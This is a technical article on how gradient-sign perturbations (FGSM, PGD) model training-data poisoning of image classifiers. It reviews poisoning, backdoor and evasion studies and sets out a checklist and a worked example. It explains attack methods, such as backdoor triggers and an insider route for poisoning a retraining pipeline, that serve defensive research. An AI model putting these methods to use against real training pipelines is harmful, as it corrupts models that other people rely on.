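# Simulating training-data poisoning with gradient-sign perturbations: what the method models and where it falls short

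## What gradient-sign attacks and data poisoning are

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, so that the model gets it wrong although a person would see little or no change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method. Data poisoning targets an earlier stage, when the attacker changes the data a model learns from and so damages the resulting model.

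Researchers use FGSM and its multi-step variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), to generate corrupted training data for study or for testing defences, although Goodfellow and colleagues did not design FGSM for poisoning. How well FGSM simulates poisoning depends on how the problem it solves relates to the one a poisoner faces.

### Evasion and poisoning

During training, an algorithm adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, its weights θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the classifier does on an input x whose correct label is y. During deployment, the weights stay fixed and the classifier labels new inputs.

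The standard vocabulary for attacks at training and at deployment comes from AI 100-2, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), places evasion attacks at deployment and poisoning attacks at training. An evasion attack changes an input at test time and leaves the model untouched. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In one documented case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies malware, and the service began to misclassify that family.

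The attacker who put stickers on the sign needed physical access to it, while the one who poisoned VirusTotal needed access to its incoming data before the next round of training. The taxonomy separately lists attacks that tamper with the model's weights as model poisoning, which gradient-sign simulations do not cover.

### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

FGSM takes a trained model, keeps its weights fixed, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇x L(θ, x, y), rather than with respect to the weights as in training. This gradient has one number for each feature of the input (for an image, each colour value of each pixel), giving the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases.

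Write gᵢ for the i-th of these numbers and δᵢ for the change the attacker makes to feature i. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side as large as possible, under the rule that no feature may move by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The rule applies to each feature separately and the sum has one term per feature, so the attacker can maximise it term by term. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ = +ε for a positive gᵢ and δᵢ = −ε for a negative one. Putting the features back together gives the method:

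x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

It may look wasteful to throw away the sizes of the gradient's entries and keep only their signs. A small example shows why it is right. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.1. The sign step moves every feature by the full 0.1 and raises the linearised loss by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.062. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry just meets the limit, moves the features by 0.1, −0.02 and 0.004 and gains only about 0.052. It leaves budget unspent on the smaller entries. (If the limit applied to the overall Euclidean length of the change, the gradient's own direction would be the best one. The sign belongs to the per-feature limit, which the literature calls the max norm or ℓ∞.)

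The total increase in the linearised loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so invisible changes can have large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the perturbation shifts a linear model's output by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. The shift grows with the number of features, though no feature changes by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 features. With ε set to 8/255 of a pixel's range, the linearised loss rises by about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry. Random noise of the same magnitude has a much smaller effect because the increases and decreases it causes cancel on average.

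For logistic regression, a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit ε. Their model for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed at ε = 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The method also worked on deep networks, which are not linear. At the same ε, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits from the MNIST dataset. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 87.15% error at ε = 0.1.

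### PGD: many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient at one point and uses it for the whole step of size ε, as if the loss were linear over that distance. On a deep network, this approximation is often inaccurate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the approximation is less accurate in the direction FGSM uses.

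The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, normally smaller than ε, and t counts the steps. Π projects the result to the nearest point within the budget. With a per-feature limit, this means clipping any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Implementations usually clip to legal pixel values as well. A single step of size ε from the original input is FGSM.

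To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. This is good evidence about fooling a finished model, but the experiment did not test what happens when somebody trains a new model on the perturbed images.

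Both methods have a variant that steers the model towards a particular wrong answer. The attacker replaces y with the wanted label and subtracts the sign of the gradient, which lowers the loss on that label. Researchers who study evasion call this a targeted attack, but it is different from targeted poisoning.

### What a poisoner may want

NIST's taxonomy sorts data poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy until the model is no longer worth using. The oldest known poisoning attacks were availability attacks. One, from 2006, fed misleading network traffic to a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. Another sent a spam filter junk mail padded with words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. A small amount of poison can do serious damage to a simple model. In *Towards Poisoning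 of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) almost doubled the error of a logistic-regression digit classifier with poison making up less than 6% of its training data. But the victim can notice the damage by monitoring the model's ordinary accuracy.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs while leaving its other answers unchanged. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine a luggage scanner whose training images an attacker has subtly altered so that it lets one particular bag through. The scanner does well in every test until that bag arrives. In experiments, they altered 0.1% of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and made a newly trained network misclassify a chosen picture that they had not altered.

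A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker plants this association during training and adds the trigger to an input later. Vassilev and colleagues note that only backdoor attacks need control over both training and test data. With control over both, the attacker does not have to decide in advance which input to corrupt.

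Attacks also differ in how the poisoned examples are labelled. In label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, such as pictures of cats marked "dog". This takes no knowledge of the model, but an attacker who wants to ruin overall accuracy may need to flip a large share of the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to a human. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, as when antivirus software labels files that strangers have uploaded. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) instead emphasises that the poison images seem unmodified and correctly labelled.

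A gradient-sign perturbation with a small budget meets both descriptions. A perturbed picture of a frog still looks like a frog and keeps the label "frog". But clean-label attacks on general accuracy usually assume that the attacker can perturb a large fraction of the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the survey whose framework inspired NIST's poisoning categories, calls this "a very demanding setting".

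### The poisoner's problem and the problem FGSM solves

An attacker who poisons data has to think one move ahead. The victim will train on whatever the attacker supplies, and only the resulting model counts. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, set this out for availability attacks as a problem with two levels. In slightly simplified notation:

Attacker: choose δ, within the budget, to maximise the average of L(θ(δ), x, y) over clean inputs x

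Victim: θ(δ) = the weights that minimise the sum of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training set

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, with the victim's training as the inner problem and the attacker's choice of poison as the outer one. The weights are written θ(δ) because they depend on the poison. The attacker's objective is scored on unaltered inputs, so x appears there without δ. In practice, the attacker estimates this score on a held-out set of clean examples.

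Other goals change only the attacker's objective. For targeted poisoning, the attacker minimises the loss on one chosen input paired with the wrong label. For a backdoor, the attacker measures success on inputs carrying the trigger and usually also requires accuracy on clean inputs to stay high.

FGSM and PGD address a problem with one level:

Attacker: choose δ, within the budget, to maximise the sum of L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training set

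The weights θ* belong to an existing model, the crafting model, and stay fixed, so this problem involves no training. The best change to one image doesn't depend on the best change to another, so the images can be processed one at a time. In the two-level problem, by contrast, every δᵢ helps shape the same weights, so the value of one change depends on all the others. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the poison affects the attacker's score only through those weights.

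The loss on the perturbed training images appears in both problems. In the one-level problem, the attacker raises it under the old weights, while in the two-level problem, the victim lowers it by training new ones. A high loss before training therefore does not guarantee a bad model afterward.

For example, suppose every input has a single feature, with all class A examples at −1 and all class B examples at +1, and the crafting model predicts B for any positive value. FGSM moves each example towards the other class. With ε = 0.5, the examples land at −0.5 and +0.5. This solves the one-level problem, because it raises the crafting model's loss as far as the budget allows, but a victim trained on the moved points will put its boundary somewhere between them and classify every clean example correctly. With ε = 1.5, the classes swap sides, so the victim learns the reversed rule and misclassifies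 every clean example.

So the one-level problem is a substitute that has to be tested by experiment. Fowl and colleagues chose it deliberately and found that it could ruin image classifiers trained entirely on perturbed data.

### Why the two-level problem resists exact solution

To improve a poison image with gradient methods, an attacker needs to know how changing one pixel would change the final score. By the chain rule, this requires knowing how that change would shift the weights produced by an entire training run.

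For simple models, this question can be answered by solving a system of linear equations. If the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no higher local minima, its gradient is zero at the trained weights, and differentiating that condition gives the equations for the shift. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe how earlier attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression relied on this method, and why it fails for neural networks. The equations involve the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. For p weights, storing it takes memory proportional to p² and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. For a network with ten million weights, modest by current standards, the Hessian would have 10¹⁴ entries and take up some 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

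Some methods avoid writing the table out, but they still require training to have reached an exact minimum. That isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because their loss has many local minima and training stops at a point where the loss is low enough to be useful.

The other method is to treat training as one long calculation and differentiate back through every step, which researchers call unrolling. Huang and colleagues estimate that this calculation has about 100,000 steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which used small networks. Differentiating through all those steps produces only one update to the poison, and each further update requires a new training run.

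Randomness in training also makes poisoning harder, and computing power alone does not remove this difficulty. A network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples are both random, and the attacker knows neither. Huang and colleagues found that poison crafted against a single network overfitted to that network's weights at one point in training and failed to steer newly initialised networks. The attacker therefore needs poison that works across the training runs a victim might plausibly carry out, rather than poison that is optimal for one run.

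Bilevel optimisation is NP-hard even without neural networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that the problem remains NP-hard when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic.

Attacks designed for poisoning use approximations, and these have improved. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues developed an efficient way to compute gradients through model training at scale, and report outperforming earlier accuracy-degrading attacks by an order of magnitude. This weakens the old claim that differentiating through training takes too much computation to be practical. The solution is still not exact, because a gradient gives a direction for improving the current poison but doesn't guarantee finding the best one. Small test cases also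 remain common. For example, the poisoning experiments in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) use logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers.

### Why people use gradient-sign attacks instead

The most obvious reason to use FGSM is that it needs little computation. It requires one trained model and, for each image, one forward and one backward pass through the network. Perturbing a whole training set this way takes about as much computation as one epoch, or one round of training on the same data. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps of PGD, which is roughly equivalent to 250 epochs. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained each of their victim models for 200 epochs. MetaPoison approximates the two-level problem by looking a couple of training steps ahead, and Geiping and colleagues estimated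 that one such attack takes the equivalent of 8,893 epochs, though caching and parallel computing can reduce the burden.

The one-level method also requires the attacker to know little. Because it perturbs each image separately, a company could perturb its users' photographs as they arrive, without having the full dataset. The model used to craft the perturbations can have a different architecture from the victim's model.

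The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes ready-made implementations of FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method and PGD, according to the contents list of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). CleverHans provides FGSM through a single function call, although the formula in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits the sign function.

This convenience can lead researchers to apply the habits of evasion research to poisoning. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes building a "poisoned dataset" of 13,000 images in ten classes, with a further set of 500. To choose a method, the researchers ran FGSM and PGD against ConvNeXT, an image-recognition network, with a perturbation radius of 0.1. PGD fooled the network more effectively, so they used it to build the dataset. That comparison ranks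 the two methods by how much they harm a finished model, which is the one-level score. Ranking them as poisons would require training a fresh model on each method's output and measuring its accuracy on clean images.

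## Checking whether an experiment tests poisoning at all

An experiment tests data poisoning if the researcher trains a model on altered data and then scores that model on clean data. Some published work described as "poisoning" skips one or both steps. This check comes before questions about budgets or attack strength, because without a model trained on the altered data, the accuracy figures don't measure the effect of poisoning.

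*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds the same requirement into its version of the two-level problem, where the score is the trained model's error on the unperturbed distribution. The attacker never alters the test data, which is the only data an evasion attacker alters.

The score also needs a baseline. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) has a protocol worth copying. For each pairing of dataset and model, the researchers train on the unmodified training set, then retrain under each poisoning condition, and leave the clean test set unchanged. In their backdoor experiment, they stamp a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabel those images as class 0. They then score the victim model both on clean test images and on test images from other classes that carry the square.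 Altered test images belong in a backdoor experiment because the trigger is part of the attack. One weakness is the use of a single fixed random seed throughout, which makes the runs repeatable but doesn't show how much the accuracy would vary by chance.

To test targeted poisoning, the researcher checks the victim model's prediction on the attacker's chosen input, without altering that input. An attacker might also want a model that keeps its clean accuracy but is more vulnerable to later evasion attacks. To test for that, the researcher would run the same evasion attack on the victim model and on a cleanly trained one. All of these tests compare two models that differ in their training data, whereas a test of evasion compares two versions of an input on one model.

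### Three designs that go by the name of poisoning

Evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse because both involve tampering with data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning (in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data), warns that evasion is "sometimes misclassified as data poisoning". Yet its own section on poisoning describes an attack that nudges a handwritten 1 towards a 7, so that the image still looks like a 1 but the model classifies it as a 7. That outcome is evasion, because poisoning would change how the model classifies other people's digits after training on the altered one.

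In the simplest experiment that people call poisoning, the researcher trains a classifier on clean data, perturbs the test set with FGSM and reports the fall in accuracy. *TrISec* (2018), which looks for imperceptible perturbations that fool a trained network, calls its goal an "inference data poisoning attack". Perturbing test inputs can show how sensitive a trained model is to small changes in its input, which matters for deployment. It gives no information about training, because the model never trains on the perturbed inputs.

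A researcher may instead perturb a whole dataset and call it poisoned, but never train a victim model on it. This can show whether a detector can tell perturbed images from originals. But because the experiment doesn't test whether training on the perturbed images would harm a model, it can't measure how much harm the detector prevents.

An experiment measures poisoning only if the researcher perturbs training data, trains a victim model on it and tests that model on clean data. The result holds for that model, perturbation budget and poison fraction, and may not carry over to others.

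NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls, so readers can use it to sort an unfamiliar paper quickly. If the attacker in an experiment can alter only test data, the experiment tests evasion, even if the paper's title mentions poisoning.

An experiment can retrain a model on perturbed images without testing poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacking and Safeguarding Image Datasets* (Chowdhury, 2025) used FGSM with ε = 0.1 to cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy from 78.19% to 49.32%, then trained on clean and FGSM images together, which is adversarial training, a defence. The defender makes new perturbations against the current model for each mini-batch and judges the result by accuracy on new FGSM images. A poisoner has to fix the perturbations before the victim starts training, and wants the victim's model to fail on ordinary images.

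The algorithm that makes the perturbation doesn't show whether an experiment tests poisoning either, because the same algorithm can be used for evasion. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses one algorithm for both attacks to produce a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many files. For evasion, the attacker adds the change to malware at test time. For poisoning, the attacker adds it to harmless training files, which keep their correct label, so that the victim model learns to associate the change with harmless software. Malware with the same change should then pass as harmless.

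A double-purpose perturbation like this can fool even a model trained on clean data, so some of the malware that evades the poisoned model would have evaded detection anyway. To measure the effect of poisoning, a researcher has to run the same triggered malware through a cleanly trained model as a control and compare the two success rates.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A small classifier shows how far the test-time figure and the retraining figure can differ. It uses one strong feature and many weak ones, like a set-up that Tao and colleagues analyse, but with different numbers.

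There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature with mean 0.5y and 100 weak features with mean 0.1y. Every feature also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than the signal in any single weak feature. Together, the weak features still predict the class better than the strong one does.

The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. Its weights are the class means of whatever data it trains on: the average of each feature in class +1, which is the same as the average in class −1 with the sign reversed. Write w for the weights and m for the class means of the test data. The total, counted as positive when it points to the correct class, averages w·m and has a standard deviation of ‖w‖, the Euclidean length of w. The classifier is right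 whenever this total is above zero, so

accuracy = Φ( w·m / ‖w‖ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

With plenty of clean training data and clean test data, w and m are both (0.5, 0.1, …, 0.1). Then w·m = 0.5² + 100 × 0.1² = 1.25, and ‖w‖ is the square root of that, 1.118. Accuracy is Φ(1.118), or 86.8%.

All of this classifier's weights are positive, so FGSM moves every feature by ε away from the correct class, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The class means of the perturbed data are therefore (0.5 − ε, 0.1 − ε, …, 0.1 − ε).

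Take ε = 0.05 first, which is half the average of a weak feature. For the test-time attack, the weights stay as they were and the test means fall to (0.45, 0.05, …, 0.05):

w·m = 0.5 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

accuracy = Φ(0.725 / 1.118) = Φ(0.648) = 74.2%

Now let a victim train on a fully perturbed training set and face clean test data. The two lists swap places, so w·m is still 0.725. But the new weights are smaller, and so is the noise in the total. Their length is √(0.45² + 100 × 0.05²) = 0.673, which gives

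accuracy = Φ(0.725 / 0.673) = Φ(1.078) = 85.9%

The perturbation lowers accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points when applied at test time, but by less than one when used as poison. At test time, 101 small shifts all push the total in the same direction while the noise stays the same. In the training data, the same shifts halve the averages of the weak features, but those averages still point to the correct class. The answers depend only on the proportions of the weights, because halving every weight would not change the sign of any total. Those proportions have changed modestly, and the strong feature now has nine times the weight of a weak one instead of five.

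At ε = 0.2, the budget is twice the weak average, so the perturbed means are (0.3, −0.1, …, −0.1), and every weak feature points to the wrong class as strongly as it previously pointed to the right one. In both calculations, w·m is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. The original classifier's accuracy on perturbed test data is Φ(−0.85/1.118), or 22.4%. The victim's weights have length √(0.3² + 100 × 0.1²) = 1.044, and its accuracy on clean data is Φ(−0.85/1.044), or 20.8%. The victim has learned the wrong sign for all 100 weak features. Tao and colleagues require a budget of at least twice the weak average for this reason.

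The table collects these figures and adds the remaining combination, a victim trained on perturbed data and then tested on more data perturbed in the same way.

| | Scored on clean data | Scored on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 86.8% | 74.2% at ε = 0.05; 22.4% at ε = 0.2 |
| Trained on perturbed data | 85.9% at ε = 0.05; 20.8% at ε = 0.2 | 74.9% at ε = 0.05; 85.2% at ε = 0.2 |

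Only the lower left cell, compared with the upper left one, measures availability poisoning. It is easy to report the lower right cell by mistake, by perturbing a dataset before splitting off the test set. At ε = 0.2, the victim would then appear to work well, with 85.2% accuracy, while getting four out of five clean examples wrong. At ε = 0.05, the victim would appear damaged when there is almost no damage.

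If the attacker in this example perturbs only a fraction p of the training set, each of the victim's weights falls by p × ε, because the weights are averages. With ε = 0.2 and a poison fraction of 10%, the weights are (0.48, 0.08, …, 0.08), and accuracy is Φ(1.04/0.933), or 86.75%, compared with 86.82% with clean training data. The same perturbation reduces accuracy to 22.4% when applied at test time. Here it lowers accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because there are nine clean examples for every perturbed one, which keeps the weights on the weak features positive.

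At a poison fraction of 50%, the perturbed and clean halves cancel exactly on the weak features, whose weights become zero. The victim has only the strong feature left, with a weight of 0.4, and its accuracy is Φ(0.2/0.4) = Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. Accuracy falls to chance at a fraction of about 60% and below chance at higher fractions.

A test-time score can make a harmful perturbation look helpful. Suppose the attacker moves every feature by 0.2 towards the example's own class, which lowers the loss. The original classifier then gets 99.9% of the perturbed examples right. But a victim trained on those examples scores 86.2% on clean data, slightly below the baseline, because it relies too heavily on the weak features. Tao and colleagues study a setting where the attacker moves only the weak features. They prove that moving them towards either class raises the error on clean data, and that moving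 them towards the wrong class always raises it more.

These percentages should not be applied to a neural network, which doesn't simply average its training data. Fowl and colleagues found that PGD perturbations too small to notice can do severe damage to neural networks. The example shows only that the test-time drop does not determine the damage from retraining, so a researcher has to measure that damage.

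### A detector for images that no victim trained on

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone aim to detect poisoned images before a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many tasks, trains on them. The concern is reasonable because developers of such models collect billions of images from the web and filter them automatically, so nobody looks at most of them. Whether the experiment tests poisoning depends on what its images represent.

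Gupta and Passerone chose PGD over FGSM because it fooled a pretrained ConvNeXT more often. On ten classes that the network had classified almost perfectly, FGSM with a radius of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 91.16%, and PGD reduced it to 8.4%. Both figures belong in the upper right cell of the table above.

They then passed the original and perturbed images through ImageBind, a pretrained model that turns an image into a list of numbers summarising its content, and trained ordinary classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. There were 500 original and 500 perturbed images, and each classifier was trained on between 10% and 50% of them. A support vector machine classified all the remaining images correctly at every training size. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 96.67% accurate when trained on 10% of the images and reached 100% at 40%.

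The larger tests used 13,000 originals and 13,000 perturbed images from the same ten classes, and two collections of faces with 10,000 and 140,000 images, half of them perturbed. The support vector machine did best on all three. For the faces, Gupta and Passerone made the perturbations with a different model, a four-layer convolutional network. The tests therefore showed that the detectors could recognise PGD perturbations even when the subjects and the model used to make the perturbations were unfamiliar.

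Gupta and Passerone also tested the detectors on 100 images perturbed with FGSM and 100 perturbed with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a model err. The detectors performed well on the FGSM images and less well on the others. The size of the FGSM changes may be part of the reason, since larger changes should be easier to spot. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the 8/255 that is common in work on small images.

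This work includes no victim model. ConvNeXT and ImageBind were already trained, and the four-layer network was used to generate perturbations. The only models that learn from the perturbed images as a group are the detectors, which are trained to recognise them. "Poisoned" here means perturbed by a PGD attack using gradients from ConvNeXT or, for the faces, from the four-layer network. The 13,000 perturbed images might ruin a model trained on them or leave it almost unharmed, as the two budgets in the worked example did.

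The model under attack also differs from the models that need protection. Gupta and Passerone discuss systems such as DINOv2, which learns from images without class labels. ConvNeXT's mistakes on ImageNet classes are weak evidence of how perturbed images would affect that kind of training. Testing this would require training one small self-supervised model on the perturbed images and another on the originals, then comparing the two on a clean task.

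An earlier detector study, *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025), did include a step of this kind. It uses the discriminator from a generative adversarial network, the model that learns to tell real images from another model's imitations, to look for poisoned images. To find out how much harm missed images would do, the researchers also trained a simple convolutional network on increasing amounts of poison. They recorded its overall test accuracy, its accuracy on the poisoned class and on the others, and the attack's success rate. More poison and larger perturbations lowered accuracy and raised the success rate, with an effect even at a magnitude of 0.01. Such figures help readers judge how much a detector's misses matter, and collecting them adds little work because the network can be small.

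### A dataset registry and an attack at inference

The location of the altered data can mislead a reader as easily as its name. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) examines a malicious insider in a computing cluster that runs Kubeflow, a platform for training and deploying models. The cluster has a registry where users keep their training datasets. The insider copies the trained model from storage, applies FGSM to the clean dataset and uploads the result to the registry.

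Bouras and colleagues measure how the perturbed images affect the model already in use, and they describe this as an inference-time attack. They leave attacks on the training phase to future work, so the paper doesn't claim to test poisoning. A reader could still expect poisoning from the setup, because the next training job might pick up the insider's dataset.

The model is a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 64.36% at ε = 0.15, 48.36% at ε = 0.20 and 33.43% at ε = 0.25. When accuracy on incoming data drops more than 5% below a stored baseline, the system retrains the model from its old weights for 20 epochs on PGD images generated during training.

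The defence worked well at inference. When its PGD budget matched the strongest FGSM attack, the retrained model scored 89.40% on the insider's original images and 83.27% when the attacker recomputed the perturbations against the retrained model. Accuracy on clean digits was 98.83%. On the insider's original images, the defence was weakest at every attack strength when its budget was smaller than the attacker's. The same was true for recomputed perturbations except at an attack strength of 0.25, where the largest defence budget, 0.30, gave the lowest accuracy, 82.22%. Bouras and colleagues recommend a defence budget equal to the attacker's or slightly larger.

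In the training run that produced the 98.83%, the defender made new perturbations against the current model at every stage, while an attacker's dataset would stay fixed. The figure is therefore not evidence that training on perturbed digits is harmless. A test of poisoning would train a new classifier on the files the insider uploaded and score it on unaltered digits.

The architecture does suggest a poisoning route worth testing. If the retraining job took its data from the registry, an insider could upload a perturbed dataset and then send the deployed model enough perturbed inputs to set off the 5% alarm. This evasion attack would trigger retraining on the poisoned data. The results don't show how much damage this would do, but Bouras and colleagues could test it with little more than the equipment they already have.

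### Label flips for poisoning, FGSM for evasion

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues, October 2026) treats poisoning and FGSM as separate attacks throughout. The researchers train a small quantum classifier, a circuit of four quantum bits with 24 adjustable parameters, to recognise denial-of-service traffic, in which an attacker floods a server with requests. They poison the training data by flipping labels, and use FGSM only on the test inputs of trained models.

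For the poisoning experiment, they relabelled 5%, 10% or 15% of the attack traffic as benign, then trained new classifiers from five random starting points at each rate. They flipped the labels before setting aside a validation set, so the defender, like a real victim, could not use clean labels to choose the best run. The test set stayed clean. At the highest rate, they flipped 170 labels, or 8.5% of the whole training pool, which is the figure to compare with poison fractions reported elsewhere.

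At the two lower rates, the victim the researchers selected still detected every attack in the test set. At the highest rate, the selected victim classified 38.7% of the attacks as benign, and the average accuracy of the five runs fell to 76.4%.

That average would have been weak evidence on its own. Even with clean training data, some starting points led to an accuracy near 92% and others near 75%, so if the victim had been retrained only once on poisoned data and reached 76%, the starting point alone could have explained the result. The stronger evidence is that all five poisoned runs ended within about a percentage point of each other, and that the share of missed attacks rose from zero to more than a third.

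In the evasion experiment, Ajmal and colleagues count an FGSM attack as successful only if the model classified the original input correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. For poisoning, they count errors over all the attack traffic in the test set, because the inputs are unaltered and there is no earlier prediction from the same model to compare with. The percentages from the two experiments therefore have different denominators, and ranking the attacks by them would be a mistake.

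The researchers compared two classifiers with the same circuit and similar clean accuracy, one of which placed most of its inputs close to the decision boundary. At ε = 0.05, or 1.6% of each feature's range, FGSM made this less confident classifier miss 48.9% of the attacks it had previously caught, while random noise within the same limit made it miss 2.0%. The more confident classifier missed none at that budget and failed to a similar degree only when the budget was about ten times as large. The researchers also trained the two classifiers differently, so confidence may not fully explain the gap. These results matter when choosing a poison by its test-time score, because a large drop in accuracy may reflect a fragile crafting model rather than potent perturbed data.

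The FGSM attacks also carried over from simulation to a real quantum processor. On 50 samples at ε = 0.5, they succeeded 70% of the time in the simulator and 74% on the hardware. This supports a claim about evasion, but a limited one, because the researchers perturbed four processed features and not the network traffic itself. A real attacker would need to gain access to the system's internals or find traffic that produces the same feature values.

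The poisoning in this study consists of wrong labels, so the results provide no evidence about gradient-sign poisoning. To test that, the researchers could apply FGSM to the 1,600 training examples, keep the correct labels, retrain from the same five starting points and count how many of the 284 unaltered attacks in the test set the new classifiers miss.

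## Building the perturbed training set with ART or CleverHans

To run the gradient-sign test that the network-traffic study left open, a researcher needs a training set that contains FGSM or PGD perturbations. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and CleverHans can both compute them, but the researcher must choose which examples to perturb, on what scale, with which labels and against which model. A wrong choice seldom triggers an error message and more often produces a plausible accuracy figure for a different experiment from the one the researcher intended.

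### The two libraries in 2026

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library that IBM started and moved in July 2020 to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's group for AI software. The PyPI page for ART v1.20 lists four threats it covers: evasion, poisoning, extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (working out private facts about the training data). ART works with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and several decision-tree packages.

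CleverHans is narrower than ART. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University wrote it with Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the FGSM paper, and about two dozen others. They wanted researchers to measure robustness with the same attack code, because a badly implemented attack can make a model look robust.

Neither project is very active. ART's latest release, 1.20.1, came out on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Trackers disagree about how well ART is maintained. In May, beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) dated the last commit to 13 November 2025 and classed the project as "dying". In June, OpenTrain dated the last change to 12 December 2025 and listed no obvious maintenance risks.

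CleverHans has gone longer without an update than ART. Its latest release is v4.0.0, and in spring 2026 Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* page showed no change to the code for almost two years. SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab* lists Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 as the tested versions, both from 2020 or earlier. ART is the better choice for new work, and CleverHans is mainly useful for reproducing older results.

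With either library, the researcher should report the version number and every attack setting. CleverHans's developers raise the major version number whenever a bug fix changes benchmark results, so results from different major versions may not be comparable. Old ART scripts can also break because version 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page.

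### Evasion attacks and poisoning attacks in the code

CleverHans offers only evasion attacks. Every attack in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* takes a trained model and an input and returns a changed input. The version 4 README also focuses on benchmarking models against adversarial examples. A researcher who uses CleverHans for poisoning therefore has to write the retraining and scoring code separately.

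ART keeps the two kinds of attack in separate modules. FGSM is in `art.attacks.evasion` under the name `FastGradientMethod`, next to `BasicIterativeMethod` and `ProjectedGradientDescent`. The attacks designed for poisoning are in another module, and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* page documents eleven of them:

| What the attacker wants | Attacks in ART's poisoning module |
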